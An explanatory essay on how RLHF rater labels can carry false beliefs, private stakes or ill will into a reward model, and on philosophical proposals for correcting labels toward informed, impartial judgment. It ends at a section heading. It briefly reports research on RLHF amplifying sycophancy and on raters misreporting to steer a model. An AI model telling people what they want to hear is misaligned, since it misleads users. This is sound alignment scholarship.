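# Correcting human ratings toward informed and impartial judgment

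## What a rater's label is and how it can mislead a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use this method for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

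Raters' picks reflect whatever influenced the raters, some of whom are misinformed, stand to gain, or dislike the people an answer is about. Philosophers faced a similar problem long before chatbots, when they asked whether a society that tries to give people what they want should count wants based on error or spite. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have not settled whether developers should correct raters' picks before training on them, or toward what standard.

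A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's answers so that developers can use the verdicts in training. A label is one rater's recorded verdict on one comparison. The reward model is the model that learns from these labels.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond in the form of an answer, and training on tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. AI systems now produce many of the comparisons that people once made. The leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, and the mix of human and AI comparisons they use is not public.

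### From two answers to a label

A developer has a model generate two answers to a prompt. The rater, who often works for an outside vendor under written instructions, sees the answers side by side and may compare them on a graded scale, with either five points and a tie in the middle or eight points and no tie. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. This removed information about how strongly the rater preferred one answer.

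Suppose a user asks whether a certain vitamin works. Answer A is that trials found no benefit, which is accurate. Answer B is a confident assurance that the vitamin works. The rater sells the vitamin and picks B.

The developer now has a prompt, two answers and a mark next to answer B. The mark means only that the rater preferred B to A, and one answer would have been marked even if both were false. Many datasets also include a timestamp and some include a rater identifier, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that identifiers are not always available and that records of a rater's workload or earlier tasks are usually missing.

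The question a rater was answering is also less clear than it looks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might be doing: applying the developers' own standards to cases the developers have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took the first approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly by how well the raters agreed with them. That same year, Anthropic's team mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Yet OpenAI's raters were also told to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves a rater to guess whose standard applies. Coyne expects such wording to produce a mix of different kinds of judgment,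 all recorded in the same way.

### From labels to a reward model, and on to the chatbot

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. To fit those numbers to the labels, developers need a rule that links rewards to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A)

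Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding 5 to every reward does not change it, and a reward of 2 does not by itself mean "good".

Training penalizes the reward model for each label by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen answer. Suppose 100 raters compare the two vitamin answers and 70 choose B. If p is the model's probability for B, the average penalty is −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Turning the formula around gives the fitted difference:

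d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The calculation gives 0.85 whether the 70 who chose B misread the trials, had stock to sell, or were pharmacologists who knew of better trials. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so its figure will be close to 0.85 but not exactly that. It also generalizes, so if confident claims keep winning, it can learn to give higher scores for confidence itself, including in answers about products that no rater saw.

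In the last stage, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use an exact formula for the ideal result of this training to trace how a lean in the labels reaches the chatbot. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. B's reward is 0.85 higher than A's, so the odds of B against A grow by a factor of e^(0.85/λ).

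Suppose the two answers started out equally likely. With λ = 1, when the chatbot gives one of the two, it gives B 70% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With λ = 0.5, it gives B 84% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds in favor of B are about 4,800 to 1, so the chatbot almost never gives A. Small preferences are amplified in the same way. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shift in raters' choices from 50% to 53% changes the reward difference by only 0.12, but at λ = 0.1 this more than triples the odds. Real training stops short of the ideal, and they say that nobody has measured the size of the effect in a deployed system.

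The direction is better established. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, at the same ideal optimum, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates with high reward among the starting model's answers (with extra weight on the very highest scores). They apply this result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they already believe or want to hear.

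### False belief, private stake, ill will

The vitamin seller's label could be at fault for more than one reason.

The seller may wrongly believe that the trials succeeded, and so read both answers carefully and honestly pick the one that looks true. Shapira and colleagues describe how a reward can become biased this way, when raters favor answers that match their own misconceptions. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they do not test that.

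Or the seller knows that the trials failed, and picks B because sales go up if readers believe it. Showing the seller the trial reports would change nothing, because the choice comes from a private stake. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters like this, who care what the finished model does and will misreport to steer it. The existing methods they examined are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. In their worst case, a single strategic rater ruins the result for everyone else by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that no rater actually cares about. But with k raters, a method that never rewards misreporting can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. These are worst-case theorems about a simplified setting, so they don't establish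 how often raters cheat or how much one seller could do among thousands of raters.

The remaining fault is ill will. In a second comparison, two answers are equally accurate, but one mocks a group the rater dislikes, and the rater picks it for that reason. The rater may have every fact right and makes no money from the choice, but wants other people to be treated badly.

The faults can overlap, since a seller may come to believe the sales pitch. They also seem to call for different remedies. Information might correct a false belief, and a developer could avoid a private stake by finding a rater who has none, but neither step does much about ill will. The label is the same kind of mark in every case, so the developer cannot tell from it which remedy applies.

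### Wanting an answer and judging it better

A rater's label can express a preference ("I want this") or a judgment ("This is better"). The seller who knows about the failed trials can want B to spread while judging A to be the better answer. Whether the label reflects the preference or the judgment depends on the question the seller is answering. The seller can sincerely pick B when asked "Which do you prefer?", but would be lying to pick B when asked which answer is accurate.

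Coyne gives examples of how wording tips a rater one way or the other. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" calls on the rater's knowledge, whereas a bare request to say which output they prefer need not ask for evidence about anything. Lambert reports a similar distinction from development economics in different words, with "choice" for what I want and "preference" for whether X is better than Y. (Here "preference" always means the wanting.)

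The Bradley–Terry formula treats the two alike. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly objects that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a surface-level liking the same way. This hardly matters for some prompts, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where there is little to get right or wrong and what counts is mostly whether people like the poem. It matters more for a question about whether a vitamin works, because someone may act on the answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the target altogether. It argues for standards that suit the system's social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

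Some labels may express neither a preference nor a judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In one classic study, respondents who got the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable views when one answer is plainly better, but they worry that raters may make up a view on the spot about contested matters such as harm or political neutrality.

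### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random error has no consistent direction. If raters' errors are independent and average out to zero, collecting more labels shrinks their effect. If the true share is 70%, the measured share will typically be within about five percentage points of it with 100 raters and within half a point with 10,000.

That precision doesn't help if the raters lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that if a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing B has shifted by δ, B's overall share moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. They are writing about strain and fatigue, but the same arithmetic applies to a false belief. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that raters who know the trial results choose B 20% of the time, and raters who think the trials succeeded choose it 90% of the time. If five in seven raters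 hold the false belief, B's share is 70%, even with a million raters. With no false beliefs, the fitted difference would have been ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, in favor of the accurate answer. Instead it is +0.85. The difference becomes positive once more than about 43% of the raters are misinformed.

If raters are merely careless, so that everyone knows the trial results but one label in five is random, B's share rises from 20% to 26% and the reward difference shrinks from −1.39 to −1.05. More labels will not correct this either, but A still gets the higher reward. The standard RLHF model accounts only for this kind of error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain that the model multiplies the reward difference by a fixed "rationality" parameter, which treats every departure from a rater's real view as uniform noise. Lowering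 the parameter moves the predicted split toward 50–50 but never past it, so under this model a 70% vote for B can only mean that raters value B more.

Shared working conditions also make the raters' lean harder to estimate, though they don't change its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustration, since no one has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

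*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a simulation of how random and consistent rating errors affect models that learn to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges. The models still performed reasonably well when random noise contaminated 30% of the ratings, but did worse when ratings were consistently shifted up or down. However, the lowest reported scores come from 50% contamination, so they aren't directly comparable with the results at 30%.

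Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency skewed the real ratings in two existing datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors that average to zero should not cause such shifts. But removing raters also changes whose values remain in the sample, so part of the shift may come from losing people who saw harm differently.

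### The proposal to train on a corrected verdict

One response is to train the reward model to predict the idealized judgment instead of the label. The idealized judgment is the verdict a rater would give if they were accurate about the facts and impartial between those affected. The formula stays the same, and only the share that goes into it changes. If 20 of the 100 vitamin raters would still choose B under those conditions, the developer fits −1.39 instead of 0.85.

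Horter and colleagues recently developed a machine-learning version of part of this idea. They assume that people hold true preferences which cognitive bias can obscure, and they try to learn what a person would have preferred without the bias. Their method addresses errors of reasoning. The idealized judgment is broader, because impartiality is also meant to correct for the seller's profit and the rater's contempt. No dataset records this judgment, so a developer would have to infer it.

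People who have thought about flawed preferences disagree about what, if anything, should replace them. One approach corrects the rater's factual beliefs and reasoning but leaves the rater's basic values alone, which gives an informed preference. Another, which Robert Goodin calls preference laundering, leaves out or revises some preferences before adding them up, and could exclude the vote for mockery. A third uses what an ideal observer would approve of, meaning an imagined judge who knows the facts, has no stake, and is the same for everyone. Some people reject all three and would count every label as given but limit what the model may do, for instance by forbidding false health claims however popular they are. Some skeptics doubt that there is a single answer to what a rater would judge if informed and impartial. Others grant that there might be, but argue that a record of choices cannot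 show which were mistakes and which expressed the rater's values.

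## Correcting mistaken beliefs while keeping the rater's values

The mildest of these corrections is to train the reward model on informed preferences, meaning what raters would want if they had the relevant facts, reasoned soundly and were calm. Philosophers and economists developed this idea to explain what is good for a person, and in their examples the person who makes the mistake is usually the one who suffers from it. The idea fits raters less well because their mistakes mostly affect other people.

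### A wish that rests on a mistake

The strongest argument for informed preferences is that correcting a person's false beliefs serves their own ends. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A friend who knocks the glass away overrides their choice but helps them get what they want. The choice combined an aim, quenching a thirst, with a false belief that this glass would serve it, so the person chose something they never wanted. The friend can correct that belief without any opinion about what the person's ends should be.

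The economist John Harsanyi gives a medical example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). Ron has pneumonia, and drug A is the best treatment for it. He wrongly believes drug B is best, so he asks for B, which would do almost nothing for him. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A, since he would ask for A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi calls this preference a theoretical construct. A doctor can't observe it and has to infer it from what Ron is trying to achieve.

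Information can create wants as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, though he would love it if he tried it. Pineapple could still be good for him even though he doesn't want it now.

Sobel is answering the philosopher David Enoch, who doubts that people who ground value in desire have any reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Enoch compares this to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If a person's desires make things good for that person, there seems to be no independent fact for better desires to match. Sobel replies that information improves the person's grasp of the option. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between samples and vary the order. These steps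 give the person a more accurate idea of each flavor, and the tester can take them without any view about which flavor should win.

A developer who corrects raters' labels could easily steer them toward answers the developer likes. The developer could partly guard against this by choosing the facts and procedure for the correction before seeing which answer they favor.

### What a person has to know, and how

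Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, began with the objection that people often want what they know is bad for them. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874) he gives the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne that is sure to disagree with the drinker. The drinker knows this, but the bad effects "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so they influence the desire too little. Sidgwick therefore required a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual".

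Sidgwick also saw that a way of life can change what people want. Someone may live until death as a "contented pig", with no regrets, after losing the desire for anything better. Asking that person later whether they chose well would prove little. Sidgwick's final formula avoids this problem by relying on present desire. A person's good is what they would want now if all the consequences of every available course were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination".

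Sidgwick noted that this definition involves only facts about what someone does or would desire, with no separate judgment of value. That makes it attractive for machine learning, because a developer could set the target by predicting what the rater would want instead of deciding what the rater ought to want. Sidgwick was not fully satisfied with the definition. He thought it closer to common sense to say that reason directs people to aim at their own good.

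Harsanyi's best-known version appears in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He starts from preference autonomy, his name for the principle that only a person's own wants can be the final test of what is good for that person. A person's manifest preferences are those that show in behavior, including any that come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, and a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

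Raters can fail each of these conditions. One rater has never heard of the vitamin trials. Another has read them but takes "no significant difference" to mean that the vitamin works as well as a drug. A third understands the trials but is on the two-hundredth comparison of the day and just picks the shorter answer.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes a safeguard that Harsanyi added in a 1977 book. A correction is justified if the person "would approve of this" after learning that the preference might rest on factual mistakes and how those mistakes would probably harm them. Ron would surely approve. The test leaves the final decision to the person, which matters most when informed people disagree. Harsanyi's 1992 paper considers people who are dependent on drugs. Someone who has weighed the facts and seeks treatment has an informed preference for quitting, even if they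 keep giving in. A dying patient in severe pain may just as reasonably prefer to stay on painkillers. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly.

Raters who all know the trial results could still disagree about whether a good answer should be blunt or gentle, and a developer who follows Harsanyi would leave that disagreement in the data.

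In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy, after treatments in which therapists confront patients with facts and logic. The person repeatedly and vividly reflects on the relevant information, without anyone supplying value judgments, and the desires that survive count as rational. Harsanyi gives an example of an attitude that ought not to survive this process, though he does not mention the therapy in that passage. Someone dislikes a stranger whose accent is similar to that of a bad teacher they had many years earlier. The person may hold no false belief about the stranger, in which case correcting factual errors would not remove the dislike.

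These standards are extremely demanding, and Fumagalli (2025) relaxes them in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He separates ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited mental powers, from informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and considered judgment. He places Harsanyi's true preferences in the ideal group and regards the ideal version as untenable. The informed version would suit a rater better, since the rater needs to know about the vitamin trials but not about everything. But someone then has to decide which facts are enough. Fumagalli accepts that the answer may vary with the person and the choice, while the critics he answers object that nobody can settle it without making value judgments.

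### Why Railton asks for advice

Having the facts can change what a person has reason to do. Suppose someone wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. They should look up the time. A fully informed version of this person would already know it, and so wouldn't want to look it up. If a person's good were whatever the informed version wanted for itself, looking up the time would do the actual person no good.

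Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by treating the informed self as an advisor. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes his definition of a person's good as what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. This ideal advisor knows the film times but also knows that the actual self does not, so he wants that self to look them up. Shemmer makes the same point with an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult proofs. The informed self's wish to work on a proof has little bearing on what would make the laborer's life go well.

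The film problem is especially acute for reward models because people usually ask a chatbot about things they do not know. A fully informed rater would already know everything in both answers and might find a careful explanation tedious. A developer who predicted what such a rater would like to read could end up training the chatbot to write terse answers suited to pharmacologists. Railton's question gives a better target, which is the answer the informed rater would want given to someone who has not heard of the trials.

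The informed self's advice also has to be well meant, and Shemmer points out that nothing in Railton's definition guarantees this. If an informed self wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, we would naturally conclude that it perversely wants the actual self to suffer. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what Railton set out to define. Other critics doubt that a person has only one possible informed self, or any reason to defer to it.

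### Gabriel's case against learning from choices alone

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought this debate to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences. Revealed preferences are those a system can infer from what people do. They have practical advantages, since the data is available and economists have studied the method for decades. Gabriel gives three arguments that they nevertheless lack the authority to settle what an AI system should do.

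People sometimes prefer what harms them, through ignorance, addiction, too little concern for the future, or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people's behavior, such as their sex lives, and some want to see others fail painfully. An AI system that automatically acted on such preferences could restrict other people's freedom or make them unhappy. Preferences are also adaptive, so people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has lived with misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up in comfort. An AI system that learned from such preferences could build in existing discrimination.

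A label also records a choice, so these problems carry over to RLHF. For example, a worker might ask a chatbot about unpaid overtime. The chatbot could explain that the law requires the employer to pay, or it could advise the worker to be grateful for having a job. A rater who has never received overtime pay might sincerely prefer the second answer.

Whether information would change that label depends on how the rater has adapted. Gabriel describes people who mistakenly believe that they are entitled to hope for no more than they have. If a rater believes this, learning the law could correct the belief. But in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams consider people who lack the courage to desire freedom under a severely oppressive regime, or who have never had the experience that would lead them to want it. They use these cases to support the view that something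 can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Information might not change the label of a rater who lacks courage, because someone can know exactly what freedom involves and still be too afraid to want it.

Some philosophers would therefore look at how a preference arose. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve discusses Richard Arneson's version of the theory, which measures welfare by what people would want for themselves after ideal deliberation, with full information and in a calm mood. Voorhoeve notes that a person's new view of their own welfare might be discredited if coercion, oppression or unduly limited circumstances changed their preferences. Facts and calm reasoning do not check for such influences, so a developer who wanted to check for them in the overtime label would need to know about the rater's life as well as the rater's beliefs.

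Gabriel thinks an AI system that followed informed preferences would avoid many errors that come from poor information and faulty reasoning, and might come closer to what people authentically want. But developers could no longer rely on observation alone, because they would have to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they observe. He also thinks the correction does little about self-harming or unethical preferences. He follows David Hume, who held that a person can have all the facts and choose effective means in pursuit of any end. Gabriel concludes that AI systems may need further limits on what they do even if they follow informed preferences. He goes on to favor principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

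In later work, Horter and colleagues try to correct preferences, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* abandons them. Fumagalli, writing in 2025 about welfare economics rather than AI, defends informed preferences against five objections but takes no position on whether to exclude some preferences on moral grounds, so Gabriel's worry about unethical preferences still stands.

### What happens to the vitamin seller

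In the first case, a seller honestly believes the trials succeeded and wants customers to be healthy. After reading the trial reports, the seller switches from B to A and is glad to be corrected. This case resembles the glass of bleach because the seller never wanted to recommend a useless pill.

Now suppose the seller holds the same false belief but mainly wants to make money. The trial reports correct the belief, but the seller still picks B because it helps sell vitamins.

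Harsanyi's approval test also gives an awkward result here. He would tell people how their mistakes are likely to harm them. Ron's mistake could damage his health, but the seller's mistake harms customers rather than the seller, and may have made the seller a good deal of money. The test does not require the customers' approval, and a seller who cared only about profit could reasonably refuse the correction.

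The effect on the reward model depends on how many raters have each problem. Suppose again that 70 of 100 raters choose B, and that 55 of the 70 sell the vitamin while the other 15 have only misremembered the trials. (The numbers are invented, and no developer would knowingly hire so many sellers.) Correcting everyone's beliefs moves the 15 to A. The share for B falls to 55%, and the fitted reward difference falls from 0.85 to

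d = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The wrong answer, B, still has the higher reward after the correction. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.1, a chatbot trained to the optimum gives B about 88% of the time when it gives A or B. Without the correction it would almost never give A, so the correction helps, but not enough.

More information can even make a label worse. A rater might pick A without knowing that their pension fund owns a large share of the vitamin company. Sidgwick's formula requires a person to foresee all the consequences of a choice, and one consequence of picking B is a bigger pension. If the rater is selfish enough, their informed version would pick B. A developer could avoid this by informing raters only about the vitamin, but would then be choosing which facts to share for a reason other than how much they matter to the rater's own aims.

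Asking the informed seller which answer is accurate, rather than which they prefer, might also help. But the informed-preference theories do not require that question, since they are about what people want.

Sidgwick distinguished personal good from impartial good. He began with what a person desires "for himself---not benevolently for others". He later considered what is good without reference to any particular person, and there he also required the person to have "an equal concern for all existence". The idealized judgment must be both informed and impartial, and informing the seller meets only the first requirement.

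### Whether knowing more makes people kinder

Full information might also remove much of people's ill will, if ignorance is what causes it. Suppose the rater who picked the answer mocking a group believes that its members commit most of the burglaries in town. If that belief is false and is the real reason for the dislike, showing the rater the crime figures could change the label. Brandt's procedure might also weaken a dislike that began as a chance association, like the one with the teacher's accent.

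But a belief can also be an excuse for an existing dislike. Someone who already dislikes a group may accept the burglary story because it fits that dislike, and may find another story if they stop believing this one. Reflecting on where a desire came from can also strengthen it. Someone who craves wealth because they grew up poor might remember their childhood vividly and crave wealth even more.

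The rater may not have imagined how mockery feels to its targets. Vividly imagining their hurt would give a sympathetic rater a reason to stop, but a cruel rater would learn that the mockery works. Harsanyi describes how people use "imaginative empathy" to estimate how much others gain or lose, picturing themselves in the others' position with the others' tastes and background. A bully can be very good at this. Sidgwick mentions someone who takes revenge when their true interest lies in reconciliation. Foresight might well change that person's mind because they have to live with the consequences, but a rater who mocks strangers through a chatbot usually doesn't have to.

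Brandt expected people who had gone through cognitive psychotherapy to support a broadly utilitarian moral code, one that aims at everyone's welfare. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, disputes his explanation. Piper argues that people choose a society with such a code mainly because they were already benevolent, not because of the therapy. Piper also distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test. On one reading, any desire that survives the therapy counts as rational, whatever the reason it survived, so contempt that remained after someone learned all the facts would count too.

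Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences by a separate rule rather than relying on information to remove them. He wrote that even the most careful analysis of rationality cannot show that it "entails a commitment to a humanitarian morality". Shemmer's problem with the ideal advisor gives another reason to doubt that information removes malice. If full information does not guarantee that people wish their own actual selves well, it is hard to see why it would guarantee goodwill toward strangers.

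A stronger idea of reason might reject some of a rater's aims as irrational. Gabriel notes that for Kant, Derek Parfit and others, being rational includes choosing worthwhile ends. On this view, a person who gives up health and friendships to count blades of grass is irrational, however well informed, and a philosopher could say the same of someone who aims to humiliate others. But people disagree about which ends, if any, reason requires. A developer who used this standard would have to choose among these views, and would be changing the rater's values as well as their beliefs.

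## Excluding hostile and other-directed preferences from the count

A fully informed rater may still pick a mocking answer out of ill will. Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* excludes preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total that a society should try to maximize, even when they are among a person's true preferences.

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, reasoned that people aim to promote everyone's welfare out of general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. A spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". That person's wishes for food, work or friendship count as much as anyone's, and only the hostile wishes are excluded.

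The philosopher J.J.C. Smart saw no need for this rule. Chang quotes his view that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. Smart thought people recoil from sadists because sadists do harm, which a utilitarian already counts. But counting the harm protects victims only when it outweighs other people's enjoyment.

Harsanyi's list also leaves many cases open. A rater might want a chatbot to be curt with landlords, and it is hard to say whether that preference comes from malice or from a view about housing. Harsanyi offered no general test for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and wrote that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be "a major step forward".

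### Input filters and output filters

Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), distinguishes two ways to deal with nasty preferences. An output filter leaves every preference in the count but blocks certain results, as a constitutional right does when it stops a majority from banning a religion. An input filter removes certain preferences before the count. For a chatbot, a rule against giving mocking answers would be an output filter, while an input filter would keep hostile labels out of the reward model's training data.

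Goodin notes that filtering outputs differs from filtering preferences even if the output filter acts before anyone chooses. Suppose a developer removes every answer that openly mocks a group before raters see any. A rater who despises the group can still favor the colder of the two answers that remain, so contempt still affects the label. The developer could instead remove every topic that might provoke contempt, but then decent raters would have no say on those topics either.

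Goodin prefers input filters mainly for reasons of respect. People show disrespect through their attitudes and motives as well as their actions. An output filter, such as a right, may stop the state from humiliating anyone, but a state that gives any weight to some citizens' wish to humiliate others has already disrespected the targets. He would keep output filters as a backup.

Goodin objects to a society giving official recognition to mean motives. This objection is weaker for labels, because a developer who trains on a hostile label usually does not know the motive behind it, and the people it targets will probably never hear of it. Developers have a more practical reason to filter hostile labels out of the training data. A reward model generalizes, so contempt in the data can raise the scores of mildly contemptuous answers on subjects that no rule covers.

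### Goodin's five grounds for leaving a preference out

Goodin defends laundering preferences, which means refusing to count some of them, although this seems odd for someone who set out to respect them. He argues that utilitarians usually record too little about what people want. They note how a person ranks the options, but not why the person wants something, what else the person wants, or how those wishes fit together. He draws five grounds for laundering from this extra information.

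One ground for correction is that choices can misrepresent preferences. People choose in ignorance, are swayed by how the options are framed, or try to avoid responsibility. Everyone may dodge a tax for roads, for instance, even though they would all rather pay it than have no roads. This ground justifies correcting the ratings of someone who is misinformed, and perhaps of someone who picks a noncommittal answer to avoid blame, but not of someone whose choice accurately reflects contempt.

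Another is reciprocal forbearance, in which people give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same. Two religious groups that each want to ban the other's worship could both gain by dropping the demand. The agreement may be implicit or even hypothetical. But self-interest gives people a reason to make such a bargain only with those who might otherwise interfere with them. Goodin concedes that there are "persistent minorities" whose forbearance the majority will never need, and that only moral principles can explain why a majority tolerates rules that protect them. A small group that many raters enjoy mocking could well be such a minority.

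People also have preferences about their own preferences. A rater may laugh at ethnic jokes and wish they didn't, and Goodin would count the preference the rater wants to have. He acknowledges in a note that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no reason to favor a weak wish to be better over a strong taste for the jokes. To justify favoring the wish, he appeals to people's self-respect, or to a distinction between what they value and what moves them. A developer can't use this approach with a rater who is proud of their contempt for an ethnic group, because that rater doesn't wish to feel differently.

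Goodin extends this to preferences that people hold only by implication. His example, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who fully understands the risks and refuses to wear a seat belt. The refusal probably conflicts with other things the driver wants, given their plans and commitments, and an official could act on those preferences instead. Similarly, a rater who wants accurate medical answers for their own family may be committed to wanting them for other users, but only if the rater accepts that other families matter too.

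The last ground for exclusion comes from the logic of adding up preferences. Goodin quotes Harsanyi's argument from sympathy and generalizes it. He argues that people who decide by counting preferences have some reason for doing so, and that this reason can rule out certain preferences. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery, that someone who respects choices out of respect for freedom has no reason to respect a choice to give up one's freedom.

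Treating people as equals is the reason for excluding hostile preferences that most protects the targets of mockery, because it applies no matter what the hostile person wants. But whether a developer is committed to equal treatment depends on why they collect labels. A developer who wants to find out what the public thinks is fair has this commitment, while one who only wants to build a product that customers enjoy does not and would need another reason to exclude hostile labels.

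### The sadist who needs a victim with dignity

Goodin also uses implied preferences to argue against satisfying sadistic wishes, and this is the weakest part of his case. He starts from a paradox in Hegel. A master wants recognition from a slave, but recognition means little when it comes from someone the master treats as a thing. Similarly, Goodin argues, sadists enjoy humiliating a person because the person has dignity to lose. If public policy reduced people to the level of beasts, kicking a man would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. Goodin concludes that sadists implicitly prefer public policy to respect human dignity, and that officials should follow that preference even if sadists demand the opposite.

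But depending on something is different from wanting the law to protect it. A burglar depends on other people owning things worth stealing, but need not want better policing. Goodin allows that the recognition could come from "some larger system of social values". A sadist could therefore rely on the neighbors' respect for the victim while sincerely wanting cruel laws.

The argument also does not cover people who want a group gone rather than humiliated. Chang describes an example from Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds even the presence of a small minority "very disagreeable" and would like to remove it. That desire does not depend on anyone recognizing the minority's dignity. Likewise, a rater who always picks the answer that leaves the group out does not depend on readers seeing its members as people, although a rater who enjoys mockery of the group may.

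Even where Goodin's argument succeeds, it protects victims for the strange reason that their dignity makes cruelty more enjoyable. The protection would end if the sadist came to enjoy hurting people regardless of their dignity. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill does not have this problem, and Goodin could drop the sadist's implied preference without losing much.

### Whether rating is a public role

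A developer might not have to launder raters' preferences if raters did it themselves. Goodin claims that people have several sets of preferences and apply different ones in different settings. In collective decisions, they tend to express public-spirited preferences and keep private ones to themselves.

He draws on anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and community-minded values became more important as the discussion went on. He also cites research finding that voters who re-elected politicians after prosperous years were responding to the national economy rather than to their own finances. People also support projects that will bring benefits only after they are dead.

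Goodin offers two explanations. First, someone who sees themselves as a citizen is disposed to act as that role requires. Second, one vote almost never decides an election, so voting makes little sense as a way to get something for oneself, but it can still be worth doing as a way to take a moral stand. He adds that this explanation of the economic voting is his own, not that of the researchers who found it.

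Rating resembles voting in some ways. A rater's label is usually one of a great many, so a vitamin seller has little to gain from a single dishonest label. When a developer asks raters to speak for the public, one of the jobs that Coyne describes, their role is much like a citizen's. But the Thai villagers changed their votes during a discussion with people who would live with the result, while raters usually work alone and do not have to defend their choices. Simply asking raters which answer they prefer also does not suggest a public role. The voting research is more encouraging because voters also mark their ballots in private, but they have grown up with the idea that voting is a civic duty. The evidence makes it plausible that a developer could give raters such a role, but it does not show that ordinary rating already does.

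A public role would also do little about what Goodin calls "principled malevolence". A rater who sincerely believes that a group endangers the country may see choosing the answer that mocks that group as a public service. Goodin notes that people may act more fanatically in politics than in their personal lives because a single vote has so little effect.

### Dworkin's external preferences and Hart's reply

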